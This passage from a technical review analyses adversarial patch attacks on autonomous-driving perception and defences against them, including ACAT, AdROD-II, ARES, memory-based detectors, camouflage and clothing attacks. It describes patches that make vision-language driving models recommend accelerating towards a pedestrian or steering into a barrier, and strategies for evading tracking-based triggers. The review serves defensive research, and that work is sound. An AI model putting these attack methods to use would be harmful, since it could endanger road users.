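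The coarser grid could account for most of this. A grid position covers 8 by 8 pixels in layer 2 and 32 by 32 in layer 5, so an error of one position covers much more of the image in layer 5. If the patch measured 300 by 150 pixels and the mask extended one position too far on every side, the Mask-IoU would be 0.86 in layer 2, 0.74 in layer 3 and 0.58 in layer 5, which is close to the measured scores.

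These results favour early layers. If a network's early layers don't separate the patch from the street, ACAT would have to either use a deeper layer, which would blur the mask, or go back to two passes.

### Running time

Rossolini and colleagues timed each defence on the attacked Cityscapes videos, but published the results as a bar chart without stating the times. They report that when Z-Mask detects an attack, it takes about twice as long as the undefended network. ACAT took about as long as LGS. MaskNet was relatively slow because it runs an additional network on every frame, attacked or not.

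This fits the expected reduction from two passes to roughly one. The times are averages, though, and can't be compared with the formula without the number of initialisations in these videos. Rossolini and colleagues report those counts only for the simulated scenes. They ran the tests on a server with A100 processors, so the results don't show whether an in-car computer could finish in time.

### Why the weakened patches are not an adaptive attack

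An attacker who makes a patch with $\beta=0.6$ knows that over-activation reveals patches, but does not use ACAT's trace, threshold or reset rule. $\mathcal{L}_{OZ}$ averages over all channels, so a patch can have low average activation and still stand out in the few channels that ACAT follows. Someone attacking ACAT would do better to use channels that are already strong in the surrounding street, because ACAT gives them little weight.

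The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{OZ}$ may not have acted directly on the layer that ACAT uses. According to the settings in Rossolini's thesis, ACAT uses layer 2 of DDRNet, while Z-Mask uses only layer 5, and the researchers may have computed the penalty from Z-Mask's layers. Rossolini and colleagues had also fitted Z-Mask, which supplied the starting masks, on similar patches, with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.

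The team had used a more demanding attack on Z-Mask itself. Rossolini's thesis gives its objective as

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\big(-\mathcal{L}_{BCE}(\tilde M,\bar M)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{BCE}$ measures the error between Z-Mask's provisional mask $\tilde M$ and the true mask $\bar M$. The minus sign means the attacker tries to maximize this error, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between spoiling the mask and fooling the network.

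The thesis reports no attack of this kind on ACAT. Such an attack would take more work, because each trace depends on the previous frame, so the attacker would have to optimise over sequences of frames. ACAT's threshold also switches abruptly between masking and not masking, which gives the optimisation no useful gradient, but an attacker could replace the threshold with a smooth approximation during optimisation.

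Z-Mask did well against adaptive attacks, which is some reason to think ACAT might too, because both rely on the same effect. But Z-Mask checks all the channels in its layers, while ACAT gives some channels no weight. A patch might therefore avoid ACAT's weighted channels and lose less strength than it would by evading Z-Mask.

### Filmed patches, second patches and a moving car

Neither ACAT test used footage of a printed patch, although Rossolini and colleagues had tested Z-Mask on printed patches. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* reports that patches against segmentation networks were notably less effective in the real world, so ACAT may have less damage to prevent there. But a weaker patch also gives ACAT a weaker signal to follow between frames.

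Rossolini's thesis describes a filmed test of an earlier detector, FPDA, which, like Z-Mask, looks for over-activation. FPDA's alarm measure passed its threshold in frames 22 and 24 but not in the earlier frames shown, where the patch changed the class of fewer than 15% of the pixels outside it. If Z-Mask also detected the patch late, ACAT would start late too and would have to learn its trace from a patch that was barely strong enough to detect.

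The videos contained one patch at a time, but simulated scenes 5 to 7 have two billboards, which Nesti and colleagues included for attacks with two patches. ACAT handled some of these attacks well. With BiseNet, it cut the loss in scene 5 from 5.06 points to 1.10. In scene 6, 5.33 of the original 9.50 points remained, and starting from the true mask made no difference. The team designed both patches in a scene to fool the same network, so they may activate similar channels. A patch that enters the view while ACAT is already tracking another would be a harder case, and still images can't test it.

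The simulated images and Cityscapes videos can't test occlusion properly either. A random car may block part of a billboard in some of the simulated images, but no sequence shows a patch disappearing behind a lorry and coming back. In the Cityscapes videos, the patch lies on top of everything else, so nothing can pass in front of it. ACAT's reset should help when a patch reappears, but how quickly it finds the patch again has not been measured.

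Rossolini and colleagues also report no results for ACAT on video without a patch. This is a serious omission because Z-Mask lost performance on the clean images of scene 9, and a single false alarm could make ACAT mask an ordinary part of the street for many frames.

ACAT has not controlled a car, even in simulation. It was tested on recorded video, where its output cannot change the next frame. In closed-loop driving, the network's output affects steering and braking, which change what the camera records next. If ACAT masked a stretch of clear road and the car slowed down, that stretch would stay in view longer and the error would have more time to do harm.

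## AdROD-II: running an expensive defence only after a tracked object vanishes

AdROD-II waits until a tracked object suddenly disappears from the detector's output, then tries to find it again with other detectors. It never looks for the patch and masks nothing, so it can't keep masking an ordinary stretch of road for many frames after one bad mask, as ACAT can.

Wu and colleagues published AdROD in August 2026. It supplements a YOLO detector with up to ten randomly generated variants, on the expectation that a patch that fools the original won't fool all of them. AdROD-I runs this ensemble on every frame, while AdROD-II runs it only after a tracked object vanishes.

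### From a lost track to a recovered object

AdROD-II follows each object with a Kalman filter, the method VisionGuard uses to smooth readings of the car's own motion. For every object, the filter keeps eight numbers:

$$[x,\;y,\;w,\;h,\;\dot x,\;\dot y,\;\dot w,\;\dot h]$$

The filter tracks eight values for each object. Four give the box's centre coordinates, width and height, and the other four give how fast each of these is changing. If the detector misses the object, the filter can still predict where its box should be.

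Objects also vanish for ordinary reasons, but their boxes usually shrink first as the objects recede, pass behind something or leave the view. If a box disappears without shrinking, AdROD-II puts the object on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the detector finds the object again within three frames, AdROD-II treats the gap as harmless. Otherwise it starts the ensemble.

The generated detectors run one at a time. AdROD-II keeps only the boxes that match the predicted position of a watched object, and it stops running detectors on that frame once it has recovered every watched object. If it recovers nothing for a sustained period, whose length Wu and colleagues don't give, it issues a warning and switches the ensemble off. The warning could mean either that the patch fooled every generated detector or that there was nothing to find.

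In the stop-sign example, the sign vanishes in frame 31. In frame 30 its box was 37.5 pixels wide and 125 pixels to the right of the image's centre. At the speeds measured between frames 29 and 30, the box should be 40.2 pixels wide and 134 pixels to the right by frame 33. The true figures are 40.5 and 135, so the prediction is easily close enough to recognise a recovered sign. But if the ensemble found nothing until frame 50, the box predicted from frame 30 would barely touch the real sign, which is one reason to stop looking for it eventually.

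AdROD-II locates the hidden sign, not the patch, so it can work the same way whether the patch is on the sign or on a billboard beside it. But the patch remains in the image and can fool the original detector again in the next frame, so the ensemble has to keep running until the original detector recovers. AdROD-II also restores only the objects on its list, so it can't restore a pedestrian who steps into view after the patch takes effect. Masking the patch could allow the detector to find that pedestrian.

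### Detectors that the attacker has not seen

The generated detectors come from a HyperNetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Its input is random noise, so new noise produces a new detector. Generating every weight of YOLO-small this way would take a HyperNetwork with 635 million parameters. Wu and colleagues cut that to about 10 million by generating only a small correction to the original weights $\Theta$ of each layer they vary:

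$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

$B$ has only four columns and $A$ only four rows, so the two together contain far fewer numbers than $\Theta$.

AdROD also uses the same noise to determine how it scrambles the image, rearranging the pixels inside each block of 4 by 4 pixels. The generated detectors are trained to detect objects in images scrambled this way, whereas the patch was optimised for an unscrambled image. Training uses only ordinary photographs, without patches.

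Wu and colleagues tested each component on photographs of stop signs with a digitally added patch. In the ensemble tests, they accepted a box if any of the generated detectors produced it.

| Detectors | Attack success rate | mAP with no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| Original detector, scrambled images | 0.834 | 0.132 |
| Ensemble with varied weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
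| Ensemble with scrambling only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Ensemble with both | 0.195 | 0.424 |

Scrambling alone makes results worse because the original detector can hardly interpret the scrambled images. With both components, the patch usually fails, but accepting every box also adds many false detections, and mAP drops to 0.424.

To limit false detections, AdROD-I accepts boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 and, below that, considers only the ten candidates on which the generated detectors disagree most about whether an object is present. A patch tends to fool some of these detectors and not others, whereas they tend to agree more about ordinary false detections. After AdROD-I merges the result with the original detector's output, its mAP is 0.541. AdROD-II doesn't need to filter boxes this way because it can check each one against a track.

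AdROD-I also resisted patches on other objects. It cut the success rate of a patch on cars from 91.3% of images to 24.7%, and that of a square patch on people from 58.7% to 8.8%. A detector trained on examples of stop-sign patches did about as well as AdROD-I on stop signs, but the square patch still hid people from it in 64.6% of images. These were single images, so they couldn't be used to test AdROD-II.

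### A printed patch on a private road

For the outdoor test, Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. They used the SysAdv attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues designed this attack in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) after finding that earlier patches never made a simulated car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, even though the best fooled the detector in 71% of frames.

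SysAdv corrects the way of sampling sign sizes that Han and colleagues criticised in their work on VisionGuard. When a car approaches a sign at a steady speed, the number of frames in which the sign is $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$, so a width of 30 pixels is four times as common as a width of 60. SysAdv samples sizes in those proportions, and only at distances from which the car could still stop in time.

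On the road, the patch's strength changed sharply with distance.

| Distance from the sign | Attack success rate with no defence |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | Patch ineffective |
| 12–8 m | 0.78 |
| 8–4 m | 1.00 |
| 4–1 m | 0.46 |

Wu and colleagues think the camera couldn't capture the pattern well enough beyond 12 metres. They think the drop in the last few metres happened because the patch was trained on few close-ups.

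The patch's average success rate over the approach was 0.058 with AdROD-II and 0.025 with AdROD-I. Both averages include the long stretch when the patch did nothing. If every metre counts equally and all of AdROD-II's failures came in the last 12 metres, the patch succeeded there about 10% of the time. The same calculation gives about 77% without a defence.

The result for AdROD-I agrees with an earlier test of a forerunner called PaSED. In *Parameterized Stochastic Ensemble Defense for Object Detection*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported that PaSED detected a patched stop sign in 98% of frames outdoors and 92% in a laboratory. AdROD-II adds a trigger that runs the defence only after a tracked object vanishes.

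In one recorded approach, the original detector still finds the sign in frame 125. It misses the sign in frames 126 and 127, while AdROD-II keeps the sign on its watch list. The ensemble starts in frame 128, when the detector misses the sign for the third time in a row. The written rule says the ensemble starts when the loss lasts beyond three frames, which could instead mean frame 129.

Wu and colleagues also varied the wait:

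| Wait | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0.033 |
| 3 frames | 0.058 |
| 5 frames | 0.079 |

When AdROD-II waited only one frame, almost every brief miss by the original detector started the ensemble, so it waits three frames instead. This wait also suits a common kind of tracker. Autoware, an open-source driving system, deletes a track after five missed frames in the settings that Wang and colleagues used, so AdROD-II would have two more frames to recover the sign.

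The trigger works with other detectors too. With Faster R-CNN, AdROD-II reduced the outdoor patch's success rate from 0.635 with no defence to 0.071, using at most four generated detectors. AdROD-I reduced it to 0.090 with the same number.

A third party's vehicle security challenge provided a harder test. The car drove at 20 km/h and recorded only ten frames a second, through a wide lens that made the sign look smaller. The patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames with no defence, 34.5% with AdROD-II and 31.0% with AdROD-I. A second patch, optimised at a lower resolution, succeeded in 71.9% with no defence, 34.4% with AdROD-II and 21.9% with AdROD-I.

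Wu and colleagues cut the attack's success by about half here, much less than on their own road. The samples may be tiny, though. The percentages are exactly what 29 frames would give for the first patch and 32 for the second. If those were the totals, the two modes differ by one frame on the first patch.

### What the ensemble costs

Wu and colleagues measured running time in plain runs of the undefended detector, on a small in-car computer.

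| Mode | Time per frame, in plain detector runs | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| AdROD-II, idle | 1.03 | 68.7 |
| AdROD-II, average in the outdoor attack | 5.08 | 13.9 |
| AdROD-I, always on | 13.11 | 5.4 |

When idle, AdROD-II costs almost nothing, slightly less even than LGS, the fastest of the single-frame defences that Wu and colleagues timed.

Once the ensemble starts, the cost depends on how many generated detectors, $k$, it takes to recover the watched objects:

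$$\text{cost}=1.21\,k+1.03$$

If the average of 5.08 runs covers only the frames in which the ensemble was running, finding the sign took about 3.3 detectors on average. If none of the ten finds it, the frame takes 13.13 runs, slightly more than in the always-on mode. AdROD-II therefore uses the most computation when the defence is failing, and continues to do so until it stops running the ensemble.

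The frame rates imply that a plain run takes about 14 milliseconds. At that speed, two generated detectors fit into the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames a second, and five take almost exactly the 100 milliseconds that Wu and colleagues adopt as a deadline. All ten take about 185 milliseconds. The average of 13.9 frames a second meets the 100-millisecond deadline, but a car's designers also have to allow for the frames that take longer than average.

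AdROD-II saves computation only while nothing triggers the ensemble. If a lorry quickly passes in front of a stop sign, the sign's box may vanish without shrinking much. The ensemble would then run at full load until the warning, searching for a sign that no detector can find. Wu and colleagues describe how AdROD-II recovers from false activations but don't report how often they happen in ordinary traffic, which would determine how much computation it saves on a busy road.

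### The delay at 40 km/h

At 40 km/h and 20 frames a second, a wait of three frames takes the car

$$3\times\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{40}{3.6}\approx1.7\ \text{metres}$$

closer to the sign. That can matter near the limit of braking. Under the hardest braking that Wang and colleagues considered, 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 10.3 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If it first had reason to brake when the sign vanished 12 metres away, it would have 1.7 metres to spare, and the wait would use up all of it.

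Wu and colleagues tested stopping at a stop sign in a driving simulator, with the detector and the car's controls both running 20 times a second. The car began to stop after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it always stopped before the line. With a patch on the sign, the undefended car did worse at higher speeds. AdROD-I missed no stops at speeds up to 40 km/h. AdROD-II missed none up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h.

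According to Wu and colleagues, the car missed the stop because it was moving so fast that too few frames showed the sign for AdROD-II to establish a track, not because of the wait. At 20 to 35 km/h, the car stopped slightly further from the line with AdROD-II than with AdROD-I, which sometimes took longer to recover the sign because its detectors didn't yet disagree enough. At 40 km/h, it stopped closer to the line with AdROD-II because the wait used up more of the braking distance.

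The main simulation overstates how well both modes perform, because the in-car computer can't run either mode's ensemble 20 times a second. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with slower detection. At 20 to 30 km/h, the car still rarely missed a stop or stopped on or just past the line in either mode. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II missed more stops when detection ran at only 5 to 10 frames a second, because tracks were harder to maintain and the car travelled farther during each missed frame. At 40 km/h and 5 frames a second, the car travels 6.7 metres while AdROD-II waits for three frames.

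AdROD-I missed no stops at any of these frame rates, and 5 frames a second is about what it achieves on the in-car computer. These results suggest that the always-on mode is safer at 40 km/h, even when it runs that slowly. But the simulation may not have accounted for the delay in computing each result. If an output takes 185 milliseconds to compute, the car moves 2.1 metres in that time. AdROD-I would also occupy a processor that other software may need, whereas an idle AdROD-II would fall to 5 or 10 frames a second only if other tasks took most of the computing time.

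An attack could also avoid triggering either rule in this test. Suppose that, from the moment the sign came into view, a patch on a screen repeatedly let the detector see it for one frame and then hid it for two. The detector would never miss the sign three times in a row, as needed to start the ensemble, or detect it twice in a row, as needed to stop the car. A printed patch is unlikely to flicker so regularly, but the example shows that the ensemble's trigger has to suit the rule the car acts on.

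### No earlier sighting, no trigger

AdROD-II can respond only if the original detector has found the object at least once. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider continuous suppression difficult in practice. Their outdoor test supports this view, because the patch had no effect until the car was 12 metres away. Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017, that a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to protect a car because the vote would start with many correct sightings from far away.

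Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their original tests of SysAdv. They filmed stop signs at distances from 45 to 4 metres and ran several detectors on the video. The table gives their results for YOLOv5, the family of detectors that AdROD protects.

| Distance from the sign | Clean sign detected | Patched sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 99.7% |
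| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 4.3% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 0% |

In these tests, the patch works best at a distance and hardly at all close up. Different cameras and prints may explain the contrast with the later test. Either way, the pattern is bad for AdROD-II. At 35 mph, the simulated car needed about 20 metres to brake, and with this patch it ran the stop sign in all ten runs. The outdoor test of AdROD-II began at 20 metres, which would leave such a car barely enough distance to stop.

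The table also gives a rough idea of how often AdROD-II would have a track in time. At 35 mph and 20 frames a second, the car spends about 6.4 frames in each band of five metres. If each frame were an independent chance, the probability that the detector never sees the sign between 30 and 20 metres would be

$$0.997^{6.4}\times0.934^{6.4}\approx0.63.$$

In about 63% of approaches, the sign would have no track when the car reached its braking distance, so the ensemble would still be idle. The true share would probably be higher, because successive frames look alike and the few sightings would tend to cluster. AdROD-I would not have this problem because it needs no earlier sighting.

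Road signs pose a further difficulty. In their later tests of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues found a memory for signs that lasts longer than an ordinary tracker's, which is typically under three seconds. If such a car has already stored the stop sign, failing to detect it later does little harm. AdROD-II can't help a car that has never seen the sign, so it adds most when a car has seen the sign too briefly to act on it.

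AdROD-II should be more useful for pedestrians and other vehicles, for which this kind of memory is little help, but all its tests used stop signs. A hidden pedestrian's position after three frames is harder to predict than a sign's, because the pedestrian can stop or turn.

AdROD-II may also miss objects that a patch causes the detector to mislabel. Wu and colleagues count a wrong label as a successful attack, but AdROD-II responds only when a tracked object disappears. If a patch changes the label from "stop sign" to "truck" and leaves the box in place, the track may continue, depending on whether the tracker requires the label to stay the same. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

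They suggest running the ensemble periodically in case the trigger fails, much as Themis searches on a schedule. These runs would have no track to check against, so they would need AdROD-I's method of choosing boxes. Running the ensemble on every tenth frame would raise the average computation per frame on a clean road from 1.03 plain detector runs to about 2.2. At 20 frames a second, it would check every half second, or every 5.6 metres at 40 km/h, for a sign hidden from the start, though each check would take 185 milliseconds.

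### Adaptive attacks on the always-on mode

Wu and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only against AdROD-I, on single images of stop signs. The attacker knew the whole method except the random noise that the car would use. The attacker could generate detectors from the same HyperNetwork, and optimised a patch against the original detector and a sample of the generated ones.

The most successful version of the attack used two generated detectors and raised the success rate against AdROD-I from 0.195 to 0.257. A version that was also designed to make the generated detectors agree, so that AdROD-I would not pick out the hidden sign, was less successful.

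Using ten generated detectors instead of two also weakened the attack, to 0.153. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of finding one patch that fools many detectors. But this patch fooled even the original detector in only 22% of images, compared with 73% for the ordinary patch. The optimisation may have failed, and an attacker with more time or a better method might produce a stronger attack.

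AdROD-II generates its detectors in the same way, so these results are some evidence that its ensemble would also be robust. They don't apply to its trigger, because single images have no tracks. An attacker would probably find it easier to keep the ensemble from starting than to defeat ten unknown detectors.

### ARES and the rest of the car's software

Switching to a defence that takes many times as long to run can disrupt other work on the same computer. *ARES* (November 2025) addresses this problem with a technique from mixed-criticality systems, which run tasks of differing importance on shared hardware. By default, the car uses a fast detector with little protection. When the system detects an attack, it switches to a certifiably robust detector, which has the same kind of proof as ObjectSeeker.

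A transition manager records when the attack begins and handles tasks under way during the switch. The framework also assigns priorities to tasks and formally tests whether they will all meet their deadlines. AdROD-II has no equivalent. It shortens its search when it can, but doesn't guarantee that route planning will get its share of processor time while ten detectors run.

*ARES* reports up to 8.9 times as many frames a second as its baseline. On randomly generated task sets, it improved schedulability, the ability to guarantee every deadline, by 40.8% to 62.9%. These figures measure speed and scheduling, so they can't be compared with AdROD-II's attack success rates. The speedup should be largest when attacks are rare, since a long attack keeps the slow detector running.

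The robust detector's proof applies only after the system switches to it. If the system misses an attack, the fast detector keeps running and the car has no certified protection, just as AdROD-II's ensemble does not run when a sign has never appeared in the output. The robust detector must also be fast enough to be useful once it starts. ObjectSeeker would still need about 1.4 seconds per image, compared with at most about 185 milliseconds for AdROD's ensemble, which has no such proof.

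## Attacks whose effect stays consistent from frame to frame

Most of the alarms, including AdROD-II, go off only if the patch's effect changes over time or contradicts the object's motion. None of the published attacks that Han and colleagues examined worked throughout, but those attackers had not tried to make the effect last. More recent work has attacked detectors that combine several frames, and some attackers have aimed for errors that persist.

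### Detectors with a memory

A detector that combines several frames might resist a patch if the older, clean frames outweighed the corrupted one. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) tested this on a detector that takes four images half a second apart and outputs bounding boxes for the last one. Each image passes through its own early layers, and later layers merge the results. The digital patch measured 71 by 71 pixels, about 1% of the image, and a single pattern had to work on the whole dataset.

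The older frames gave little protection, since a patch that stays in view corrupts them as well as the current one. On KITTI, the patch cut the average precision for cars from 74.8% to 13.6%. On nuScenes, another collection of driving recordings, it fell from 73.2% to 6.2%.

A further experiment supports this explanation, though it used faint noise across the whole image instead of a patch. Memory helped against a brief attack but not a lasting one. Average precision on KITTI stayed at 70.7% when only the oldest frame had noise, but fell to 2.1% when all four frames did.

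Pavlitskaya and colleagues also conclude, from comparing histories of two, three and four frames, that a longer history makes the detector more robust. However, accuracy without an attack rose from 52.2% to 73.2% over the same range, so it is hard to separate the gain in robustness from the detector's general improvement. Training the detector on patched images helped far more, raising average precision against newly optimised patches to 52.2% on KITTI and 61.9% on nuScenes.

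Many newer detectors turn the images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings, and some carry this map from frame to frame as a memory. Two papers differ on whether the memory helps against patches. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023), the patch stayed the same over time, and detectors with a memory did better than similar ones without. BEVFormer had a nuScenes detection score of 35.0 (higher is better), compared with 30.3 for its single-frame version. But a memory usually improves accuracy on clean video too, which could account for part of that gap.

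*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) reports that attacking every frame made errors build up in BEVFormer's memory, and the detector did worse than its single-frame version. The error in the map was 0.22 after a continuous attack, compared with 0.16 after an attack on only the last frame.

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of past frames from that of the current frame. They digitally inserted a traffic cone with an adversarial surface into nuScenes scenes and recorded BEVFormer's confidence score for the cone. They counted the cone as hidden if the score fell below 0.3.

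| Cone in earlier frames | Cone in current frame | Average confidence | Cones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.793 | – |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 0.239 | 71.3% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.103 | 85.6% |

The last two rows use the same current image, so the difference between them comes from the memory alone. A memory of an ordinary cone partly counteracts the attack, but the memory strengthens the attack if the cone was adversarial from the start.

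An attacker hardly needs to plan for consistency between frames. When Cui and colleagues optimised the attack without accounting for its effect on the memory, the cone was still hidden in 84.0% of cases, mostly because the object was left in place.

The effect still varied with distance. For a version of the cone optimised for several viewing angles, BEVFormer's average confidence was 0.60 at 10 metres, 0.28 at 8 metres and 0.07 at 6.5 metres. An approaching car would probably detect the cone at 10 metres and stop detecting it a moment later, which is the kind of disappearance AdROD-II is designed to detect.

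### When frames vote

A car can also use its history after detection, by letting several frames vote. Suppose a patch works in a fraction $p$ of frames and each frame is an independent chance. The probability that it wins a majority of five frames is

$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{5-k}$$

A patch that works in 25% of frames wins the vote 10% of the time, while one that works in 75% wins 90% of the time. Voting therefore weakens a patch that usually fails and strengthens one that usually works. These figures assume that frames are independent, but successive views in real video look alike, and the more alike they are, the less voting changes the patch's success rate in either direction.

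*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* describes stronger patches, whose effect stays consistent from frame to frame. They were tested in the CARLA simulator on three driving systems built on vision-language models, which use camera images to describe the scene and recommend an action in words. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it steer into a barrier beside a highway.

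The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. Each trial had 8 to 12 frames, and the longest unbroken run of bad recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. The researchers infer from the length of these runs that a rule requiring three to five frames to agree would fail, but they did not test such a rule.

Much of that length follows from the patch's success rate. If each of ten frames failed independently with probability 0.75, the longest run of failures would average about 5.1 frames. The measured runs are longer, so the failures cluster, but not dramatically. The conclusion about voting is still reasonable, because a patch that works in three-quarters of frames beats a majority vote with or without clustering.

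The duration of the failures in seconds is less certain. The frames were half a second apart, so six of them would cover about three seconds. But the billboard came into view at about 80 metres, and a car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, which is time for only seven frames. One model's longest run on the highway averaged 7.8 frames, so either the car was slower than stated or the frames were closer together. Sampling this sparse also can't show whether the failures flicker between frames. At 20 frames a second, a vote over three to five frames would cover at most a quarter of a second, which is shorter than the gap between sampled frames.

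The attacker doesn't need to know which of these models a car uses. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) used the same three models and similar simulated scenes. Patches succeeded in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames on the model they were made for, and in 64.7% to 79.4% on the other two. Even at the lowest of these rates, a majority vote across frames would usually produce the attacker's result.

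PercepGuard and AdROD-II both check bounding boxes, but these models mainly output text, which can contradict itself. With the bus-shelter patch in view, LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. A check that compared the description with the recommendation could catch those frames without using earlier ones.

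*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) also measured how long an effect lasts in a physical test. A car approached a pedestrian at about 7 km/h while a phone inside it filmed at 30 frames a second. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they had a blank sheet of A4 paper on their chest, but failed completely when a patch was printed on the sheet. At that speed the car moves about 6.5 centimetres between frames, so successive images are nearly identical and a steady effect is easier to achieve than at normal driving speeds.

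### A camouflaged car that seems to cut in

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a car appear to move sideways, whereas the attacks described above hide something or produce bad advice. The car has a fixed pattern on its bodywork. As another car approaches, its camera records the pattern from a changing angle, and its detector places the camouflaged car a little further from its true position in each frame. These shifts add up to a false path into the approaching car's lane.

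Ju and colleagues rendered the camouflage digitally onto cars in 220 nuScenes scenes and tested it over three successive frames. In the main tests, they optimised each pattern on four-fifths of the scenes in a category and tested it on the rest. The average error in the car's position across three detectors was 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. The error grew with each frame in 70.8% of cases.

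They then passed the results through two complete sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The approaching car braked hard, at 3 metres per second squared or more, in 55.3% of cases with one set and 62.2% with the other. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% comes from a much smaller test, in which they optimised and tested the camouflage on the same eight scenes with a van.

This attack is hard to detect by checking motion. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart. If Ju and colleagues used those, the false sideways speed is about 0.4 metres per second. A real car that moves 3.5 metres into the next lane over five seconds averages 0.7 metres per second sideways. PercepGuard would find no mismatch between the label "car" and the movement, even though it uses car speed, because a real car could follow the same path.

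A LiDAR sensor could measure where the car really is, and Ju and colleagues list combining sensors among the possible defences, but they didn't test any defences. The attack's clearest weakness is that it depends on the detector. Camouflage made for one detector shifted the car's apparent position in the final frame by 0.43 to 0.68 metres on that detector, but by at most 0.13 metres on another. An attacker would need to know which detector the approaching car uses, or obtain a close copy of it.

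### Clothing designed for long gaps in detection

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing pattern to keep a pedestrian undetected for as many consecutive frames as possible. Their optimisation penalises a detection more heavily when it interrupts a longer run of misses. They designed the pattern for surveillance cameras mounted above the road, which look down more steeply than a car's camera.

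The longest gap in tracking was measured with four trackers in a simulated junction with a camera mounted 4.5 metres high. AdvReal is an earlier clothing attack.

| Tracker | Longest gap with no attack (frames) | With AdvReal | With AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 | 39 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8 | 17 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The clothing suppressed detection for long periods. DeepSORT and ByteTrack fail when this happens because they link the boxes that a detector gives them. QDTrack also compares what objects look like over time, which partly makes up for missing detections. SiamRPN++ doesn't use a detector. It searches each frame for something that resembles the person's earlier appearance, so the clothing barely affected it.

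Huang and colleagues also tested AdvSerial on Sparse4D-v3, a detector for driving that passes information about objects from frame to frame. This test was digital and used the small version of nuScenes.

| Clothing pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| T-SEA | 36.2% |
| AdvReal | 36.2% |
| NatPatch | 57.8% |
| AdvTshirt | 64.6% |
| AdvSerial | 65.8% |

Huang and colleagues argue that the detector's use of earlier frames filtered out the inconsistent effects of T-SEA and AdvReal, whereas AdvSerial's effect was consistent enough to survive the filtering. The result for AdvTshirt weakens this argument. AdvTshirt is several years older and was not designed to cause long runs of misses, yet it came within 1.3 percentage points of AdvSerial. T-SEA and AdvReal may instead have failed because a pattern made for one detector often doesn't work on another. Testing the attacks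 on a single-frame version of Sparse4D-v3 would help separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues report no such test.

In the physical tests, a surveillance camera filmed people in printed clothing from a height of 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. The detector found standing people 8.7% of the time and walking people 35.6% of the time. It found walking people more often because moving arms and folds in the cloth broke up the pattern.

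With a detection rate of 35.6%, the result depends heavily on how the system combines frames. If frames were independent, a majority vote over five frames would find the walking person only 24% of the time, while a tracker that keeps an object after a single good match would find them 89% of the time. The tracker's real advantage would be smaller because misses tend to come in runs. Accepting single detections also lets in more false ones.

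Huang and colleagues suggest that keeping an object consistently undetected also avoids checks on the object's path, such as PercepGuard's, but they did not test any such check. The same reasoning applies to any patch that hides its target completely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive smoothing over time might defeat their attack, AdvSerial.

### Patches that take over an identity

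A tracker can fail even when the detector still produces many boxes. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PapMOT*, designed a patch that creates a false box largely overlapping the box of the person who carries it. Many trackers predict where each object's box will be in the next frame, then assign the object's identity to the new box that overlaps the prediction most. If the prediction has an IoU of 0.7 with the person's real box and 0.8 with the false one, the tracker assigns the person's identity to the false box, and the real box gets a new identity or none.

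Long and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of identity changes by the largest number possible. In driving videos from BDD100K, with digital patches on half of the boxes, PapMOT reached 38.8% against the ByteTrack tracker, while a patch designed only to fool the detector reached 7.6%. Corrupting the detector's output does not automatically corrupt the tracks, so an attacker has to target the tracks specifically.

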